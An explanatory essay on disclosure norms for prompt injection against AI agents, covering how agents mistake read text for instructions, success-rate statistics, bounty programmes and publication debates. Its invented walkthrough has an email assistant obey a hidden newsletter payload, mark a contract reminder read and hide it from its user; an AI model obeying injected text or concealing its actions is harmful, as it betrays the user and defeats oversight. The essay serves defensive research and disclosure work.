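# Disclosure norms for prompt injection payloads and AI agent vulnerabilities

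## What a prompt injection payload is and what disclosing one means

A prompt injection payload is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It can appear in an email, a web page, a CV, a code comment or anything else a model will read. Payloads matter most for agents, which are AI models that can act through tools, such as by reading email, browsing or running code. Whoever finds a working payload has to decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much to show. People who find flaws in ordinary software have argued over the same three choices for decades. Most of the customs and written policies that now guide disclosure for AI agents come from those arguments, though some fit agents badly.

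### Why a model may obey the text it reads

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a program that runs a loop. The program combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools into one long text, called the context, which the model continues. If the continuation contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and gives the updated context back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the user.

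When a tool returns a stranger's email, the email's text enters the same sequence of tokens as the developer's instructions. The security researcher Ariel Fogel told a conference in June that no reliable mechanism enforces a difference in privilege between the two, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. They use parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database engine separately so that it never treats the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C pointed out that a language model has no equivalent separation, because inside it there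 is only ever a next token. Whether developers can ever fully close this gap is disputed.

Developers wrap each stretch of the context in labels that give its role (developer, user, tool output) and train the model to rank instructions by role. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary. One reason, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), is that a model can mistake a passage's role and treat tool output as if it came from someone with more authority. In that paper's experiments, the degree of confusion predicted which attacks succeeded. A model might also identify the role correctly and follow the text anyway, and an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can't tell which happened.

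Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave some risk of harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools without containing any instruction. A false account number on an invoice might do this.

### An email assistant reads a hostile message

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. The invented case that follows takes its outline from one of the competition's test scenarios.

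An office manager has an AI assistant that can open her email, mark messages as read and write summaries. A rival firm knows that her company must return a signed contract by noon on Friday, and wants it to miss the deadline.

1. The rival sends her a message that looks like a shop's newsletter. Most of it is ordinary advertising. One passage, the payload, addresses the assistant and tells it to mark the contract reminder as read and leave it out of any summary.
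2. On Friday morning the manager asks the assistant whether anything urgent has come in.
3. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the unread messages, including the newsletter and the reminder. The program adds all of it to the context.
4. The model continues the context as if the passage were a legitimate instruction. Its next output is a call to the tool that marks the reminder as read.
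5. The program runs the call. No check stops it, because the manager has allowed the assistant to mark mail.
6. The model writes a short summary of the other messages. The manager sees nothing odd and misses the deadline.

The rival never interacted directly with the assistant, and the manager may never have opened the newsletter. A log of the tool calls exists, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. In the last step, which they call concealment, the agent gives the user an answer with no trace of the harm it has done.

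The severity of the harm depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant could also send mail, the same passage could include an instruction to forward the contract. The developer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Fogel warned in Poireault's report that attacks also work with only two of the three. The contract case is an example, since the harm happens entirely inside the manager's mailbox.

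### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The newsletter attack is an indirect prompt injection because the payload sits in outside content that the agent reads. David C gives another example, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the payload into the system, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions.

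A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, for example by giving advice it would normally refuse to give. Jailbreaks and direct injections overlap, and people often use the terms loosely. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* counts a jailbreak as an injection only if the prompt impersonates a role with more authority than the user has.

For disclosure, the practical difference between jailbreaking and prompt injection is who gets hurt. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot wants the forbidden answer. The office manager became a victim by asking for a summary of her mail, so she, or whoever runs the assistant for her, has a strong claim to a warning. She also can't protect herself by using the assistant responsibly.

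### Measuring and reporting an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal, and it depends heavily on what the testers count. In the competition, 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. With duplicates removed, they made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2 per cent). The rates for single models ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. But participants could try an attack privately before asking for a formal judgement, and they asked for only 67,634 judgements. As a share of those, the success rate was 12.8 per cent.

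The definition of success was strict, since most scenarios required concealment as well as the harmful action. But the rules also favoured the attacker, who saw the conversation up to the point of injection and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, and make no claim about how often real attacks happen.

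A low success rate is only limited reassurance, because an attacker needs just one text that works and can then send it to thousands of people. Some attacks also transfer, meaning that an attack made for one model or task works on another. Some strategies in the competition worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Patient attackers also succeed much more often than the averages suggest. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks had success rates close to 100 per cent against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Much of the gap between that figure and 0.5 per cent probably comes from how attempts are counted, since an attacker who keeps revising until something works may record a single success, while the competition would also count the many failures before it.

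Four more terms come from ordinary software security. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that someone can exploit a flaw. For the email assistant, it would be the newsletter containing the payload, together with a test mailbox. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports between finders and vendors. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that some disclosures include a proof of concept and others only warn of a problem in a named product.

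A CVE ID (or CVE) is a public identifier for one vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, it lets many parties discuss and share information about the same flaw, and lets software do so automatically. Scanners and security teams use it to track which vulnerabilities still need fixing.

An advisory is a vendor's public notice that a product has or had a security flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners. It lists what a good advisory contains: the affected versions, the root cause, the remedies, the CVE ID, and whether anyone has exploited the flaw, with signs that help customers recognise an attack. The list does not include a proof of concept. With prompt injection, it is harder to describe the signs of an attack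 without also publishing the exploit, because the most obvious sign is the payload's own text.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws.

### How software researchers came to disclose flaws

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately, then publishing once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The period between the private report and publication is called the embargo. Full disclosure means publishing all details without waiting for a fix.

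In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), the security specialist Schneier recalled that researchers at first reported flaws to companies privately, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers then announced flaws without the details, companies dismissed the flaws as theoretical. Companies wrote patches only after researchers began publishing all the details, a practice known as full disclosure. Schneier attributed this to incentives, because a flaw hurts users far more than the company until publicity makes it the company's problem too. He agreed that vendors should get a head start, but thought this worked only as long as researchers could threaten to publish everything.

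From October 2000, CERT/CC published reported vulnerabilities 45 days after the report, whether or not a patch existed, except in unusual cases (CERT/CC, 2000). It refused to distribute exploits because, it argued, the people who benefit from having them are few compared with those harmed by their malicious use. The current CERT/CC *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period.

After several computer worms spread in 2001, the argument turned to how much detail a disclosure should include. The security company eEye had told Microsoft in May about a hole in its web server, and waited until June 18 for the patch before publishing. The Code Red worm then exploited the hole, and critics blamed eEye for giving away too much, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the company's general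 case against publishing such detail in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. The year's worms used the same techniques as published instructions, he wrote, and in some cases identical code and file names. An administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works. Culp had an interest in the matter, but the identical file names are hard to explain unless the worms' writers copied published material. His account also weakens the case for secrecy somewhat, because patches had been out for as long as a year before some of the worms and few people had installed them.

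Deadlines became the usual compromise. Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero (2019), adopted a 90-day limit after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. The team reserved the term "coordinated disclosure" for that older arrangement, under which many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5 per cent of the flaws reported under it. The improvement seems real, although Project Zero was judging its own policy and gives no matching percentage for the earlier years.

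AI is now shortening disclosure deadlines. In November 2026 Silvanovich, in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would publish at 90 days whether or not a fix exists, moving to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, applying to flaws that Anthropic reports to others from January 2027. The main reason in both is that when one model can find a bug, another party's model probably can too, so an embargo protects less than it used to. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately.

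### Who reads a published payload

Anything a finder publishes reaches four audiences. The first is the vendor, who needs enough detail to reproduce the attack and test a fix. The second is the people who deploy or use the agent. Culp's point about patches applies less to them than it did to administrators in 2001, because the company that runs the office manager's assistant may have no patch to install. It may instead have to decide whether to remove one of the assistant's tools, and would want to test its own set-up first.

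Attackers are the third audience. Project Zero defends publishing proof-of-concept code partly because almost none of it is ready to use. A typical report covers only one of the flaws an attacker would need to chain together, and the rest takes skill and time. This defence is weaker for payloads, because a payload is plain text that an attacker can paste into an email. The remaining protection is mostly that some payloads fail outside the model or application they were made for.

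The fourth audience has no close counterpart in the older debates. Crawlers that collect web pages for training data also copy published payloads, so a payload may end up in the training data of models that researchers later test with it.

The main conflict is over whether to publish a payload's exact text. Other researchers need it to check a result, because a model's response can depend on small changes of wording and a description of the attack may not reproduce it. But attackers can use the same text unchanged. Dziemian and colleagues therefore published their test environment without its attack texts, and released 95 attacks that had succeeded on the open-weight model Qwen but failed against every closed model. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the British and American government AI institutes received everything. Outside researchers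 can run new attacks in the published environment or ask the team to run the full benchmark, but they cannot read most of the attack texts used to measure the published success rates.

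## Deciding what has been found: a string, a technique or a design flaw

The newsletter that hid the office manager's contract reminder could point to any of four problems. The person who found it may have a single string that happens to work, or a technique that anyone could use to write many such strings. The model behind the assistant may be unusually likely to follow instructions in the text it processes. Or the fault may lie in the application, the program around the model that decides which tools and data the model can reach. The finder needs to work out which it is before reporting anything, because that determines who can fix the problem and whether keeping it secret will help.

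| Finding | Who can fix it | What a fix looks like | What private reporting buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working string | Anyone who runs a filter in front of the model | A block on that text, or one more training example | A short delay for people who would only copy the string |
| A technique | Model developers and makers of attack detectors, often at several companies | Training or detection aimed at the whole pattern | Time to prepare a partial defence |
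| A weakness of one model | The model's developer | A retrained model, or extra checks around the old one | Time to lower the success rate, with no clear finishing point |
| A flaw in the application | The company that builds the application, sometimes the customer who configures it | A narrower permission, a removed tool or an approval step | A patch before attackers learn of the hole |

### What the fixes look like in practice

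Blocking a string is easy because a filter only has to match the text. David C, in guidance for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tells developers to be wary of such filters because an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

One technique can yield many strings. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, the largest group of near-identical successful attacks contained 63 texts, all from one participant. Together they worked on nine models. A developer who blocked one text would still face the other 62, and the other eight models would need their own defences.

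Defences against a technique tend to stop only some of its variations. After researchers at the security company SafeBreach hijacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations, Google hardened it against indirect injection. One of the researchers, Or Yair, then got round the new defences using phone notifications, and Google patched that too, as The Hacker News reported. There is no evidence that attackers ever used his method, so the patch may well have come in time.

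A model's weakness shows up as a high success rate across many differently built attacks. In the competition, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16.2 per cent of attempts when it operated a computer through screenshots, and in 8.9 per cent when it called ordinary tools. Only Google could retrain it, which can help a great deal. Anthropic's system card (its safety report) for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes a browser test in which professional testers' attacks succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 3.7 per cent against Opus 5. Part of that drop may come from the choice of attacks, which the testers had developed against an older model. Anthropic then added two checks outside the model, one inspecting what tools return and one blocking dangerous tool calls, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5.

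But newer models are not always harder to attack. In a coding test reported in Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1, an automated attacker succeeded in 9.26 per cent of attempts against that model, compared with 0.3 per cent against the earlier Sonnet 5.

A software update can completely fix a flaw in an application. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools, automatically loaded certain template files from any project a user opened before version 1.71.0, and these files could override the agent's standing instructions. An attacker only had to put such a file in a project and wait for someone to open it. Users can tell from the version number whether this route is open, but there is no such check for a model's general tendency to follow injected instructions.

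### Four versions of the email assistant case

Suppose that four people each find something wrong with the office manager's assistant.

The first researcher has a newsletter that makes the assistant mark the contract reminder as read. It works in six tries out of ten, but every rewording fails, so she has found a string.

The second researcher has found a technique, because he can write a new newsletter in a minute by following a pattern, and these newsletters also work on two rival assistants. Other companies besides the assistant's maker need to hear about it.

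The third researcher finds that the assistant ignores instructions in the body of a message but obeys them in scanned attachments, almost regardless of their wording. The problem disappears when she switches the same assistant to another model, which points to a weakness in the first model. The assistant's maker can change models or add a check, but can't retrain someone else's model.

The fourth notices that the assistant's summaries load images from any web address. A hostile email could get the model to include an image whose address contains private text from the mailbox, and the attacker's server would receive that text when the image loaded. This is an application flaw, and any payload the model obeys will exploit it. The maker can fix it by loading images only from trusted sites.

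The image example comes from *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* by the bug hunter Joseph Thacker (2025), which gives two more for an imagined email assistant. In one, the assistant sends mail to the attacker, and in the other, it requests a web page whose address contains the stolen data. The hostile emails are nearly identical in all three examples, but the fixes differ. The fix for the sent mail is to require the user's approval, and the fix for the web request is to limit which web addresses the assistant can visit. Thacker complains that some companies reject such reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection. He asks finders to title their reports with the harmful action instead of "prompt injection".

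Thacker's approach suggests a simple test for the fourth kind of finding, which is to assume that the model will obey the attacker and ask what the application would then let it do. He estimates that the real flaw is in what the application allows about 95 per cent of the time. That figure is one practitioner's impression and isn't based on a count, but the test is useful whatever the true share.

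The original contract case is harder to classify because the attack did two things. One was to get the assistant to mark the reminder as read, which an application rule could prevent. David C relays a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who sends a newsletter has no right to mark the manager's mail, so the assistant would lose that right while reading the newsletter. But the assistant could then no longer tidy an inbox full of strangers' mail, and the manager may have bought it for that purpose.

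The attack also got the assistant to leave the reminder out of its summary, which requires no tool. Thacker puts such cases in his remaining 5 per cent. His example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs might get it to ignore a real threat, and the only sure remedy is for a person to check everything, which defeats the system's purpose. For email he may be too pessimistic. The program could print the sender and subject of every unread message below the summary without involving the model. If the list were short enough to read, the manager would have a fair chance of noticing the word "contract".

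### Why blocking one string protects little

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and k the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the competition, 0.5 per cent. At that rate, an attacker has a 39 per cent chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 92 per cent chance after 500. If the vendor then blocks the string that worked, the attacker will need about 200 more attempts on average to find another (1 ÷ 0.005). A script can easily write and test that many, particularly against the attacker's own copy of the assistant.

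Blocking a string is more effective against people who only copy attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those on the Claude and GPT families worked again at least half the time. Someone who copies a proven string may therefore have around a 50 per cent chance of success in a closely matching situation, a hundred times the rate for a typical new attempt. Blocking the string removes that advantage, at least until the copier learns to reword it.

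### When attempts are not independent

Real success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for strong attacks on that model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares them with figures from Anthropic's two system cards. The formula's results use the single-attempt rate in the second column.

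| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula gives | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, computer use (Anthropic) | 0.54% | 200 per case | 9 of 14 cases | 1 of 14 cases |
| Sonnet 5, coding (Anthropic) | 0.3% | 200 per case | 18 of 40 cases | 7 of 40 cases |

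The main reason is that an average doesn't show how much targets differ in vulnerability. Suppose that half of all tasks have a 1 per cent success rate and the other half are immune. The average is 0.5 per cent, as before, but 500 attempts at each task will break only about half of them, and further attempts will break almost none of the rest. In the Opus 5 computer-use result, an extreme case, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same test case. In the competition, too, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios.

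*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same pattern in jailbreaks and mathematics problems. For any single prompt or problem, repeated attempts raised the chance of success about as fast as the formula predicts, but the average across many usually improved much more slowly, following a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak results follow a clean power law, so there is no agreed curve to replace the formula.

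Blocking a string is no more useful when some targets are more vulnerable than others. The immune cases didn't need the block. In the one computer-use case where attacks succeeded, about 7.5 per cent of attempts worked, so an attacker who lost a working string would need only about 13 more attempts to replace it.

Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, since each attempt has a better chance than the last. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula need not describe such adaptive attacks. For several models in the competition, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found a good strategy and were reusing it. Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because someone refining an attack will probably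 cause some.

Sending one string to many people also breaks the assumption. If a thousand assistants run the same model, one email may succeed against nearly all of them or almost none. The average chance of success might be the same as with a thousand different emails, but the worst outcome is far worse.

This dependence also limits what a run of failed attacks can show. Simon Willison (2026) discusses a test in which 6,000 attempts to hijack a real email assistant all failed. If those attempts had been independent, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05 per cent. But Willison warned that the failures don't guarantee safety against someone with a more sophisticated approach, who would be drawing from a different set of attacks.

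Scoring mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if an automatic judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of failures as successes, then after 50 attempts at each goal, almost 40 per cent of goals will appear to have been achieved when none was. A finder whose payload worked once in 50 tries should check the log and run the payload again before deciding what kind of finding it is.

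### Bargury's case for treating injections as malware

If blocking a string achieves so little, there may be no reason to report one privately. The security researcher Michael Bargury argued this in April 2025 in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on his blog, mbgsec. Vendors ask researchers to report successful injections privately, he wrote, which implies that sharing them publicly is irresponsible. Yet when a vendor blocks one prompt, another appears, often on the same day, so he argued that announcing a fix misleads customers about how safe they are.

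Bargury attributes the danger to a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, and each vendor decides how much power to give its agent despite that risk. Customers need to see what can go wrong to judge the choice, and he thinks vendors won't hold back a powerful feature without public scrutiny.

Bargury therefore proposes treating injections like malware. Security teams share the hash of new malware as quickly as possible so that others can recognise it, and nobody reports it privately to Microsoft or Apple as a flaw in the operating system. He would keep private disclosure for flaws in an agent's architecture, because a vendor can make a risky choice there without realising it and can still correct it.

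OpenAI drew a different conclusion from a similar comparison. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, likened prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and promised to identify and block attack campaigns quickly. Bargury welcomed the comparison in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), but predicted that long lists of bad prompts would fail just as antivirus software had. He added that people now generate working prompts automatically, so there will always be new ones.

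The analogy is weakest for hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it lets a defender recognise the file without having a copy. But an attacker needs no skill to change one character of a payload, which changes its hash completely. To share something useful about an injection, a researcher has to share the text, which others can use in an attack, or describe the pattern. The form of sharing that Bargury recommends for malware is therefore much safer than the nearest equivalent for prompt injections.

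Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks on language models as a new class of malware, "promptware", with seven stages that run from initial access to the attacker's final objective. Defenders can therefore intervene after the first injected sentence as well. Several of the later stages, such as gaining extra privileges or spreading to other systems, depend on what the application permits.

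### Replies to the malware argument

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes a view on which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through SQL or a language model. MITRE's public list of software weaknesses is compatible with this view, since it has an entry for prompt injection that allows people to file real vulnerabilities under it. One such vulnerability let attackers use prompt injection to extract the contents of private issues (entries in a project's task tracker) from the code platform GitLab. CIRCL's listing for the same weakness gives the exact versions affected in three ranges, the latest of which ends at 17.8.2.

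The GitLab case shows that "prompt injection can't be fixed" is too broad a claim to settle a disclosure decision. Language models are still open to injection, but the route to private data in this case was closed. Bargury's exception for architecture probably covers the case, so his position differs less from the outcome-based view than it seems to. The two positions do differ on a leak that no application change could stop without removing the feature. Under the outcome-based view, such a leak is still a vulnerability, while Bargury would call it a demonstration and publish it.

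*Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (Miessler, 2025) defends the broader use of the word "vulnerability". Miessler's example is the Pope, whose closeness to crowds is a vulnerability even though his job requires it. He argues that a flaw a company has to accept is still a flaw, and that calling it one keeps people looking for designs that avoid it. He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, since both confuse instructions with data. David C warns against relying on that comparison because it may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. The two positions are compatible, since one flaw can resemble another without being as fixable.

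David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix this flaw in older software. He argues that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and the damage, preferably through ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. If the remaining risk is intolerable, the job may be unsuitable for a language model. This supports Bargury's main premise. It also explains why application flaws should be treated separately, since most of the reliable fixes are possible there.

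Even those repairs have limits. Ariel Fogel, whose conference talk Poireault reported, said that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. Approval steps are also limited because, as Bargury notes, people grow tired and complacent if an agent interrupts them too often.

Like Bargury, Disesdi Susanna Cox starts from the fact that no patch exists, but she reaches the opposite conclusion. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes her argument that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe, because attackers can keep varying them while defenders have no fix to install. On this view, a string resembles a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can exploit before a patch is available. Miessler replies that defences that stop only 50 to 90 per cent of attacks are still worth having,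 that defenders need to study attacks to build those defences, and that capable attackers can already generate their own attacks.

How much a published string helps attackers depends largely on how hard it was to find. In the competition, strings that worked against the weaker models were plentiful but of little use against the strongest ones. The sampled attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen succeeded between 25 and 64 per cent of the time on other vulnerable models, and 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5. Strings that beat the strongest model were rare and much more useful to attackers. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model in the competition. Bargury's claim of an endless supply fits strings that beat weaker models better than those that beat the strongest, although automated attackers have been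 narrowing that difference.

A finder often can't tell from outside whether her string depends on a flaw in the application. If it does and she publishes it, she exposes every user of the assistant until the vendor ships a patch. If it doesn't and she reports it privately, customers wait somewhat longer for an example of a risk that the NCSC has already described in public. Publishing too early is usually the worse mistake, so an unclear case should go to the vendor first.

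## Reporting to the vendor: channels, scope and bounties

Engineers have to see a payload work before they can fix the agent's response to it, and that can take many attempts. The newsletter that fooled the office manager's assistant on Monday may fail on Tuesday because the model picks its words partly at random or the vendor changed the model overnight. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, notes that companies designed their reporting programmes for software that behaves the same way every time. Their forms poorly suit attacks that work only sometimes or only in a certain context. A finder can make up for much of this mismatch by including more detail than the form requires.

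### What to put in the report

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* list what every report should include: the type of issue, the product and version, any special configuration, steps that reproduce the problem on a fresh install, proof-of-concept code, and how an attacker could use the flaw. For the Copilot assistant, the *Copilot Bounty Program* adds the attack vector and the conversation ID, which presumably lets engineers find the exchange in their logs. Under Microsoft's standard awards, a complete report of a critical flaw earns $5,000 and an incomplete one earns $500.

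Neither list asks how many times the finder tried the attack, which is one of the most useful facts about a payload. An invented report on the newsletter attack might contain the following:

- Product and model: the assistant's version number, the model chosen in its settings and the dates of the tests, since a vendor can replace a model without changing the product's version number.
- Configuration: a new test account with default permissions and only the mail tool switched on.
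- Placement: the payload in the body of an unread newsletter, among twelve other unread messages.
- User's request: "Has anything urgent come in?"
- Trials: 20, each in a new conversation.
- Result: in 15 trials the assistant marked the contract reminder as read and left it out of the summary. In two more it only marked it as read.
- Comparison: 20 trials with the same newsletter minus the payload. The reminder appeared in every summary.
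- Harm: anyone who can email the user can make her miss a deadline, even if she never opens the message.
- Attachments: the exact payload, the logs of tool calls and the conversation IDs.

The comparison matters because some of the 15 omissions might be ordinary mistakes that the assistant would have made without an attack. The finder should also choose the number of trials in advance, so they aren't tempted to stop when the success rate happens to look high.

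The user's wording can also affect how often a payload works. It might work nine times in ten when the user asks about urgent mail, but once in ten when she asks for a list of all the mail she received. If the report gives only the first figure, an engineer who tests the second request will probably conclude that the attack doesn't work.

### What the four programmes accept

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25 for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a victim's agent into doing something harmful or leaking sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. *Policy Pulse* gives $20,000, but SecurityWeek's figure is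 probably right, since its article describes the rules in more detail. OpenAI's separate bounty for security flaws pays up to $100,000, as DIGIT reported.

Google's AI bounty programme, which opened in October 2025, probably pays for the harmful action and treats the injection only as the means of causing it. That would explain why two accounts of the programme seem to conflict. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. But the qualifying bugs in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. If Google does focus on the harmful action, Joseph Thacker's advice to title a report with that action is especially useful there.

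The May 2026 version of Anthropic's public bounty policy covers infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) are out of scope, though researchers can report them to a separate email address. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so a researcher would probably have to show a flaw in the software around the model to qualify.

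Even a valid report of such a flaw may earn no bounty. Anthropic is working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the dialog in which users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve commands. Until the fix is finished, it expects to close many new reports of these bypasses as duplicates. Microsoft may also not pay for types of flaw that it is already investigating broad mitigations for. A new string for a known technique is therefore unlikely to earn much.

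Microsoft excludes injections that affect only the attacker and ranks the others partly by how much the victim has to do. In a 2024 version of its severity table for AI systems, Microsoft rated an injection critical if it could steal another user's data or take privileged actions on their behalf without a click, and important if it needed one or more clicks. It classed injections that could only influence the model's output as content-related issues, which the Copilot bounty excludes.

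On that scale, the two parts of the newsletter attack would get different ratings. Marking the reminder as read is arguably a privileged action, although Microsoft might count the manager's question as user interaction. Leaving the reminder out of the summary changes only the output, so it would probably earn no bounty by itself, even though it could make her miss the deadline.

| Programme | What it pays for | What it excludes | Highest award |
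|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time, among other abuse risks | Jailbreaks, and content-rule bypasses without demonstrable harm | $7,500 |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No maximum in the policy text |
| Google, AI programme | Harmful actions and data theft, including through indirect injection | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, and injections without such a result | $30,000 |
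| Microsoft, Copilot bounty | Flaws with a security impact on other users | Leaks of the system prompt, content issues | $30,000 |

A vendor's top bounty may not apply to prompt injection. Microsoft pays up to $30,000 for flaws such as code injection, but at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", its category for prompt injection, where a critical report of low quality earns $2,000. Information disclosure pays up to $12,000, and a submission that qualifies for several awards gets the highest one, so it helps to document everything the payload achieved. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports much smaller awards for hijacks of coding agents, $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub, with no public advisory in either case.

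The companies exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes but pay for some of them through separate ones. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its private biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar offer of up to $25,000. Both programmes test a specific defence against a narrow danger, which makes it easier to judge whether an attack has succeeded.

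### Working through the 50 per cent rule

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of trials, so a finder has to decide how much evidence is enough. Ten successes in 20 trials may not be enough, because if the payload's true success rate is exactly 50 per cent, OpenAI's engineers would get fewer than ten successes in another 20 trials about 41 per cent of the time.

A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed result. It is more dependable for small samples than the usual plus-or-minus formula. If r is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 (for 95 per cent confidence), the lower end of the interval is

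(r + z²/2n − z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 14 successes in 20 trials, r is 0.70 and the formula gives a lower bound of (0.796 − 0.223) ÷ 1.192, or about 48 per cent, so the true rate could still be below the threshold. For 15 successes, the lower bound is (0.846 − 0.213) ÷ 1.192, or about 53 per cent, so the whole interval is above the threshold.

The lower end passes 50 per cent when there are more than n/2 + 0.98√n successes, so more trials let a finder demonstrate a rate closer to the threshold.

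| Trials | Successes needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 200 | 114 | 57% |

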